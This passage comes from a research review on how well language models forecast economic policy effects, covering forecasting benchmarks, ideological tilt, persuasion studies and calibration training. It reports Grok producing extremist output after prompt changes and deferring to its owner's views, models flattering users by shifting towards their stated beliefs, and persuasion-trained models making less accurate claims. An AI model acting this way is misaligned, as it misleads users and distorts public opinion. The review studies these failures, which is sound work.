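*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on results that were not public when the models' training ended. Vivalt gave the models detailed plans that economists had published before running their trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The results of these studies first appeared in 2026 and covered subjects such as AI tutoring, support for job seekers and school phone bans. The studies provided 3,068 forecasting targets from 39 papers. The main analysis used the 1,459 targets, from 36 papers, that matched the published results closely enough.

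Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, which put different outcomes on one scale. For a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half the population, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six models, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for such an outcome.

The table gives the average squared error for the 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards. The second column removes the sampling error in the trials, which even a perfect forecaster could not predict. It covers the 19 papers for which Vivalt could estimate that error.

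| Forecast | Squared error | Squared error without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers. Those benchmarks are easy to beat, because the average of unrelated trials contains little information about a new one. A harder benchmark is to predict each trial from earlier trials of the same intervention. This method had a squared error of 0.0352 in an older collection of development studies, after Vivalt adjusted for the size of the effects. GPT-6 Astra's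 error was lower, but it was measured on different trials, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The models also gave a range that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. It did so between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the width of the range helped show which forecasts to trust.

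Newer models are not the main reason these results look much better than those on direction. All three studies included Claude Opus 4.6. It got 62% of He's directional cases and 73% of EconCausal's economics findings right, yet its forecasts for Vivalt were almost as good as GPT-6 Astra's. Scoring explains part of the difference. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.05 standard deviations and the trial finds 0.01, which isn't statistically significant. Vivalt's measure treats this as a small error, while EconCausal would mark a prediction of "positive" as wrong. A minister deciding whether to fund the policy would usually care more about the size of the error.

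Vivalt's test also addresses Cochrane's complaint that Tetlock asked experts what would happen rather than what a policy would do. It uses forecasts of the effects of interventions that people then carried out.

But most of the studies were randomised trials that left the wider economy unchanged. If a trial helps a few hundred people find work sooner, employers won't change the wages they offer. A national programme might lead them to change wages, and people might also adapt to it in advance, as they did to inflation in the 1970s. Accurate forecasts of trials are therefore weak evidence that a model could have predicted how the Phillips curve would change.

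The plans may also have helped the models a good deal. Researchers often state in a plan what they expect to find, so a model could do well partly by repeating their forecasts. The models' forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A few plans included pilot results or made-up example figures, but the models still beat the benchmarks when Vivalt left out those papers.

### Forecasting without a causal model

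People can forecast well without knowing what causes what. For example, someone could predict rents from allowances under Finland's 80% rule without knowing whether allowances affect rents. Much of the recent progress in AI forecasting has been on questions that can be answered without causal knowledge.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions about future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from another set of questions. At Metaculus, four of the ten professionals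 still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker bots to the consensus made it much worse.

These are good results, but a bot can forecast an election without knowing how a policy would change it. Predictions about AI legislation show the same gap. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. One task was to predict which of 99 bills would pass. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress had a balanced accuracy of 86%, which is the average of its accuracy on bills that passed and bills that failed. A language model given the text of the bills scored 80%, or 89% when it also had a list of earlier events. The simple rule predicts well, but it wouldn't help a legislator work out how to get a bill through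 Congress.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict which flexible workers in China enrol in a pension. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on workers it had not seen. They suggest using it to simulate new policies, but they tested it only on choices made under existing rules. One of the model's inputs was whether a worker had enrolled before, which can be an excellent predictor of enrolment even if the model cannot predict how many people would enrol because of a new subsidy.

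PolicyCast also tested whether models predict a policy's effects better when the work is divided among several agents. Models predicted whether a policy would benefit or harm each of 34 groups, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs. Asking about all the groups in one prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than giving each group its own agent, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights benefits and harms equally. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. A likely reason for the single prompt's advantage is that one group's loss is often another's gain, which an agent that considers only chipmakers can't take into account. This is a reason not to split one causal model into pieces, but an adviser could still keep several complete models.

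That comparison tested old models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B). It scored their predictions against Claude Sonnet 4.5's interpretation of expert analyses, not against measured effects. The scores therefore measure how well the models anticipated expert opinion, which is closer to predicting the consensus than to predicting what a policy does.

### Recall or reasoning

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without understanding the causes. A 2024 paper by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues was more optimistic. It reported 92% accuracy on questions about what would have happened if something had been different, though the questions used everyday or artificial scenarios.

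For a client, the dispute matters mainly when a policy is new. A model can give good advice about daycare fines just by recalling the Israeli study, but there is no study to recall for a policy that nobody has tried.

If models only recited findings, as the parrot view holds, they should do better on famous studies. An analysis by He found no relation between how often researchers had cited a study and how often models got it right (p = 0.84), which He takes as evidence against the parrot view. But He chose all 40 cases for their prominence, so the test was unlikely to detect a relation. Lee and colleagues also found no relation, across 1,804 findings that varied much more in prominence.

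They also asked the models to name the paper behind each of 68 findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title, journal and at least one author for 78% of them, and GPT-5.2 for 7%. For any given model, naming the paper was only weakly related to getting the sign right. However, the three models that recognised the most papers, all versions of Gemini, also had the three best scores on the economics findings. This could be because better models are better at both tasks, but memory of the papers may have contributed to Gemini's lead.

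Results that appeared after a model's training are better evidence, because the model can't have memorised them. Lee and colleagues assembled 101 new pairs in which the study to predict came out after August 2025. The models' average accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 72.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6% to 82.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76.4% to 55.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved. The new pairs also differed from the old ones in other ways, so memory can't explain all of the changes. Vivalt's forecasts are even stronger evidence, unless answers leaked in ways the checks missed. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in places such as seminar abstracts and news reports. The models also still beat the benchmarks when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model had forecast best.

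This rules out simple recitation as an explanation for most of the models' success, but it doesn't show that they use a causal model. An AI model could forecast the result of a new tutoring trial by extrapolating from similar trials, which usually had small positive effects. That method works well unless a policy changes something that was the same in all the earlier cases.

A better test would change one causally important detail and check whether the forecast changes by the right amount. Suppose housing supply is rigid and tenants use 80 cents of each extra euro of housing allowance to bid for flats. Rents should then rise by 80 cents per extra euro. If the allowance instead goes only to tenants who stay in their current flat at a fixed rent, they can't bid with the money and rents should hardly move. A model that has only learned that allowances raise rents where supply is rigid would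 predict a large rise in both cases. A tester could also invent an economy, state its equations, and ask the model to predict the effects of policies that no paper has studied.

Among the studies here, EconCausal's reversed pairs come closest to this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on them, while GPT-5.2 scored 48%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, the newest models in Vivalt's study, were not tested on these pairs or on He's test. They forecast trial results well, but it is unknown how often they would detect that a familiar finding no longer applies.

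## Ideological tilt and influence at scale

A model that predicts policy effects well on average can still make most of its mistakes in one political direction. This is the main danger of an adviser that commits to one causal model. If the model's assumptions come from a political outlook, the adviser's recommendations on wages, health and taxes will all lean the same way. An adviser is *ideologically captured* when its conclusions follow a political outlook more closely than the evidence.

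A political outlook mixes values with beliefs about facts. A prompt in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes left-leaning economists as caring a lot about who gains and loses, often seeing government action as necessary, and tending to trust evidence of market imperfections. Right-leaning economists care more about efficiency, are more sceptical of regulation, and tend to trust evidence that markets are efficient. The client can decide how much weight to give efficiency, but it is ideological capture if an adviser trusts studies according to which side they help.

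### Mistakes that lean one way

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of lean in the 10,490 findings of EconCausal. For each finding, four language models predicted what effect a supporter of government intervention would expect and what a supporter of free markets would expect. For example, a supporter of intervention might expect employment to stay steady after a rise in the minimum wage, while a supporter of markets would expect less hiring. The models' input included the study's title, which can give away the result, but not the result itself.

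The models decided by majority vote which effect each side would expect. A finding counted as contested if the two expectations differed, as they did for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications. One accepted 94% of them and the other 98%, although it is easier to accept a label than to choose the same one independently.

The published result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 of the contested findings, the market side's in 371, and neither side's in the rest. Lee and colleagues had 20 models predict the results and measured tilt in two ways. The *accuracy gap* is a model's accuracy on the 507 findings minus its accuracy on the 371. The *error tilt* is the number of mistakes that favoured intervention minus the number that favoured the market, as a percentage of all the model's mistakes on those 878 findings.

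| Model | Accuracy when intervention side was right | Accuracy when market side was right | Accuracy gap (points) | Error tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
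| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the intervention side was right. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and the two larger Claude models. All 20 were less accurate on contested findings than on uncontested ones, by about 13 points on average.

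An accuracy gap alone does not show ideological capture, because the intervention side was right more often in these findings. Suppose the intervention side is right in 58 of 100 findings. An adviser predicts that side's effect 58 times, 45 of them correctly, and the market side's effect 42 times, 29 of them correctly. The adviser makes 13 mistakes in each direction and favours intervention as often as the evidence does. But it gets 45 of the 58 intervention findings right (78%) and 29 of the 42 market findings right (69%), a gap of 8.5 points, which is the same as the closed models' average.

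The 20 models behaved much like this adviser. Of their predictions that matched either side, 59.5% favoured intervention, compared with 57.7% of the published results. The error tilt is therefore a better sign of ideology than the accuracy gap. By that measure, the closed models leaned only slightly towards intervention on average, the open models leaned further, and several recent models leaned towards the market. The accuracy gap still matters to a client, because most models will give worse advice when the market side is right.

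Lee and colleagues also checked whether the market findings were harder. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared 352 findings from each side with the same mix of subjects and ratings. The average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still had a gap, so difficulty, at least as GPT-5-mini rates it, explains little of it. But the balanced adviser in the example would also keep its gap after such matching, so the check can't distinguish ideology from a sound sense of which side is usually right.

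The gap averaged 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade, which had just 38 findings. A health minister therefore has more reason to worry about it than a trade minister.

Adding one example to the prompt did not remove the tilt. The researchers showed models a finding on a similar subject that favoured one side, then asked them about another finding. When the market side was right, closed models scored 66.5% after a market-friendly example and 66.9% after an intervention-friendly one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better after an example favouring the wrong side (80.0% against 68.8%), though the two figures cover different sets of findings. The examples had only subject codes in common with the questions, which may be why they influenced models less than the related studies used in EconCausal.

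Some of the tilt seems to come from the later stages of training. Qwen 3-8B's error tilt rose from +1.9% before it was trained to follow instructions to +16.9% afterwards, and the larger Qwen 3-14B's rose from −2.0% to +9.6%. Both models already had accuracy gaps of about 10 points before this training. Two small models from one company aren't enough to show what happens elsewhere, and the Claude models' lean towards the market suggests that other companies' training has different effects.

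### A market-oriented tilt

Gürdal and Torul found a lean in the other direction when they compared models with individual economists on the same proposition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, whom they class as market-oriented, 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists outside the main schools. It matched economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, whom they class as more interventionist, 1.9 points more often than it matched those outside the main schools. Ten of the 15 models leaned towards the market-oriented group.

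These differences are small, and an economist's employer is a crude guide to their politics. The models also almost never choose "Strongly agree", so they will tend to match whichever group of economists chooses it least, which could explain part of the result.

The models' written reasons leaned the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution and Daron Acemoglu of MIT. On the 346 propositions where the imitations' answers differed by at least two points on the five-point scale, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons more like the imitation Acemoglu's. But this result depends on the same fragile similarity scores as the estimates of hidden conviction, and on one model's impression of two economists.

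Lee and colleagues' result and the market-oriented tilt in the votes can both be true, because the first comes from comparing models with published results and the second from comparing them with economists' opinions. If economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley are more interventionist than the published results, a model that falls between the two will look interventionist in the first comparison and market-oriented in the second. The tasks also differ, since many of the propositions in the votes are about what a government *should* do. And Gürdal and Torul did not test the Qwen and Llama models, which had some of the largest tilts towards intervention.

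For the three models with published figures in both studies, the conflict mostly disappears:

| Model | Extra agreement with market-oriented economists over interventionist ones (points) | Error tilt in Lee and colleagues (negative = towards the market) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.9 | −5.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.3 | −3.9% (fast version) |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.8% |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest it makes more sense to ask which way a particular model leans than to ask about AI in general.

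A model's values can lean as well. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked a language model to evaluate policies such as trade liberalisation and tax changes, given their predicted effects on growth, inequality and other outcomes. Because the prompt supplied the effects, the evaluations showed how the model weighted the outcomes. It gave growth the least weight in most scenarios, which Chupilkin interprets as a lean to the left. A client can correct this lean by stating their own priorities, but a false belief about a policy's effects is harder to correct because the client usually asked in order to learn what those effects are.

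### Telling Grok to seek the truth

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly instructed its chatbot Grok to resist received opinion. In May 2025, its instructions for answering posts on X described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to TechYes. They also named truth-seeking and neutrality as its core beliefs.

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. By 8 July,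 Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI blamed something else. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that a software update had accidentally brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One of them said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line is missing from the history of instructions xAI had published. Outsiders therefore can't be sure which words caused the outburst. On either account a few lines of text were enough, and asking for well-substantiated claims didn't prevent it.

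On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4, which Musk said would be "maximally truth-seeking". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's first. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. In a test by the news agency AFP, reported by SpaceDaily, Grok wrote that a New York mayoral candidate's proposal for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision", but it did not cite Musk in most of AFP's tests.

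xAI then told Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The line about politically incorrect claims was also back, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports.

The *New York Times* tested the effect of the successive instructions by applying them to Grok and asking it 41 questions from a political survey. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the instructions caused the shift and that xAI could not fully control its direction.

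Grok still relied on other sources when it distrusted established ones, and a test before the 2026 US midterm elections suggests how much those sources matter. Researchers told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

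OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The prompt also required a recommendation but included no information about what the voter cared about, so each model had to supply the values itself.

Grok is weaker evidence against committing to a causal model than it may seem, because its published instructions specified an attitude but included no account of how the economy works and did not require probabilities that anyone could score. The case is stronger evidence of an owner's influence, since one company changed a popular adviser's political answers several times in a few weeks.

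### When many people ask the same adviser

Talking to a chatbot can change people's minds about policy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people in which chatbots argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. On average, the chatbots shifted opinion about 50% more than videos of human advocates for immigration did. The videos lasted a minute at most, so some of the difference may be due to the length and format of a conversation.

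*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, describes a large study in which one AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about six percentage points. It also describes experiments in three countries where the effects of a three-round conversation partly persisted for over a month.

Training or prompting an AI model to be more persuasive can also make its claims less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. The experiments used models to persuade people, which an adviser should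 not be trying to do, so the results probably overstate the influence of ordinary advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of advisers matters. Suppose a fifth of voters ask a chatbot about a reform, and its advice moves their support by six points. If they all use the same chatbot, national support moves by 1.2 points, enough to decide a close referendum. If they divide evenly among ten chatbots that lean in independent directions, the leans partly cancel, and the typical net shift is about 0.4 points (1.2 divided by the square root of 10). If the ten leans have a correlation of 0.77, the typical shift is about 1.1 points, only slightly less than with one chatbot.

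Existing models agree with each other about economics far more than economists do, 69.4% of the time against 39.1% across all of Gürdal and Torul's propositions. Part of this gap arises because the models use fewer labels. If answers were picked at random in each group's typical proportions, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. But answers were also much more correlated between models (0.65) than between economists (0.37), and the use of fewer labels is unlikely to explain that on its own.

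On the midterm races, however, Grok and GPT agreed less than 10% of the time. Models also adapt to the person asking. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) found that six models shifted their answers towards users' stated beliefs, even on factual subjects. A model that does this, like those that agreed with the user in Pradhan and colleagues' study, is more likely to harden people's existing opinions than to bring everyone round to one opinion. A firmer adviser would reduce that problem but increase the risk that everyone hears the same mistake.

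### Do the models' errors spread to people?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether forecasters have picked up AI models' mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

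The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events nobody could have predicted.

To look for influence on people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the crowd's movement towards the truth explained this. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the truth, a 10-point difference between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. The crowd's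 forecasts also did not become more alike.

This test could easily have missed a real effect, since Spiro estimates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one observed. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore the models, because the crowd was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. The test used the first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the three models in the study did not yet exist. It is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when the best bots roughly match professional forecasters and deferring to the bots is more tempting.

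Spiro also found that, even before ChatGPT, the human crowd tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology questions, both overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. Five subjects is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. If so, someone who checks a hunch with a chatbot may see their own mistake repeated and take it for independent support.

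### The tilt of a consensus

Defenders of committed advice can reply that an adviser who reports the consensus also has a tilt, which comes from the choice of experts and is harder to see. All 15 models Gürdal and Torul tested agreed more with the Clark Center's American panel than with its European one, by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Finnish official who asks what economists think of housing allowances may therefore get an answer with an American slant and no warning of it.

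Every model was less likely to match an economist's answer the more confident the economist was, by an average of 1.9 points for each extra point of confidence. Very confident economists more often hold minority views, so an adviser that reports the majority view tends to leave out the most confident dissenters.

The published evidence can itself be tilted. Of the contested findings that matched one side, 57.7% matched the intervention side, but Lee and colleagues warn that this share partly depends on which questions economists study and which results journals publish. An adviser who summarised the literature perfectly would pass on any such distortion. A neutral tone doesn't prevent bias either. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which reports a *Washington Post* test, found that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every political question with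 only left-leaning arguments, although OpenAI promises objectivity.

Critics can at least dispute the assumptions in a stated causal model, such as the assumption that tenants will bid with their allowances, which they can't do when an adviser says only that "most economists expect rents to rise."

The reply is persuasive when the client has economists who can check the assumptions and when the stated model actually produced the advice. It is much less persuasive when the advice goes to the general public. Few people who ask a chatbot about rent control will look up how quickly their city can build homes, and a firm answer may sway them whether or not it states its assumptions.

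## Training a model to be as confident as its record allows

Firm advice can sway people even when it is wrong, so a developer who wants a model to give firm advice also has to teach it when to be unsure. Developers do much of this through *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a question several times, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns about confidence therefore depends on how confidence affects the score.

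### Guessing and hedging

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. Its score is also the same whether it states the guess with high or low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages overconfidence, and they cite earlier studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

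A human rater who dislikes firm claims has the opposite effect. Suppose the rater approves of 70% of hedged answers, 80% of firm answers that turn out right and 30% of firm answers that turn out wrong. If a firm answer has probability *p* of being right, its chance of approval is 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.7 only if *p* is above 80%. On policy questions the rater usually can't tell which answers are right, because the outcome is years away. If the rater therefore approves of 60% of all firm answers, the model gets the most approval by hedging on everything, even where the evidence is clear. Stray and colleagues found approval for balanced answers, which suggests that real raters could have some of this effect.

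A proper scoring rule removes both incentives. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the model states *q*. The Brier score charges (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*. If *p* is 70%, a stated confidence of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

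The distance between *q* and the outcome has to be squared. Without the squaring, a model that estimated a 70% probability would have an average loss of 0.42 if it output 70% and only 0.30 if it output 100%.

Adding a rater's preferences to a proper scoring rule also makes it improper. If the rater deducts a further (*q* − 0.5)² for confidence, the best *q* is halfway between *p* and 50%, so a model that is 90% sure will say 70%.

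### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier score creates a problem when the model also chooses the answer it rates. If the model reports its true probability *p* of being correct, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong. A model trained on that score alone could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

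Damani and colleagues solve this by combining the two rewards, a method they call *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A model that states its real chance of being right, *p*, earns an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

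The same method fails with the logarithmic score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 a model would earn for deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper rule whose penalties are bounded, if correctness gets enough weight.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level.

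The table uses *expected calibration error*, for which zero is a perfect score. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps.

| Training | Correct, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Correct, six new tasks | Calibration error, six new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
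| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task it was trained on, the model given the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, the same as if it had always claimed to be certain. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the RLCR model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

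Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. On new tasks, though, the RLCR model's error was still large, and its confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. Tetlock's foxes also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100% when they imagined many scenarios.

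### Training on resolved questions

A language model's training data stops at some date, so the model hasn't learned how later events turned out. Developers can ask it to forecast those events, give it only news from before each outcome, and score the forecasts immediately.

One early method had models produce pairs of forecasts and trained them to prefer the one closer to the outcome. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy by 7% to 10% over both the original models and copies trained on random outcomes.

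In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones, showing it each question once, in date order. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market price still did much better, at 0.151. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062.

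Even with a proper scoring rule, training can make a model overconfident if the algorithm rescales the rewards. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each forecast's reward with the average for several forecasts on the same question. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. Suppose an event is 90% likely and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. On average, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.01. But dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so training pushes the model towards 100%, which scores better nine times out of ten.

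Turtel and colleagues found that the standard version put 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, although the model sometimes wrote gibberish or mixed English with Chinese. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed that the division harms forecasts, mainly by worsening their reliability. It hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome happened.

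Ye and colleagues also got more training out of each event by having their model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates, so 1,028 events produced 3,965 forecasts to score. On a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for every possible outcome, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event improved the score only to 0.668. With identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Giving either model the articles found by the trained model, instead of those found by the untrained one, improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The training therefore mostly helped the model turn evidence into probabilities.

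Training questions can also be generated from news articles instead of taken from a prediction market. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated this way, using another language model to check the outcomes. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

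Better calibration doesn't always make forecasts useful. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions that traders had not already treated as settled. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But both models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Forecasts can also improve without special training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had so far combined off-the-shelf models with good information-gathering.

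Even RLCR's reward can teach a model to hedge. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A model trained with that reward answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average (*p*²). Chandak and colleagues added another point for each correct answer, which raised that guess's average reward to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose and the Brier score was no worse. A minister needs an adviser who will name unlikely outcomes, because an unlikely effect of a rent cap, such as a collapse in building, may matter more than the likely ones.

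### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model may have learned more about its own reliability than its stated confidence reflects. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for this knowledge with probes, the simple classifiers that Pradhan and colleagues used to detect a model's position. The probes predicted from a model's activations whether its forecast would turn out right.

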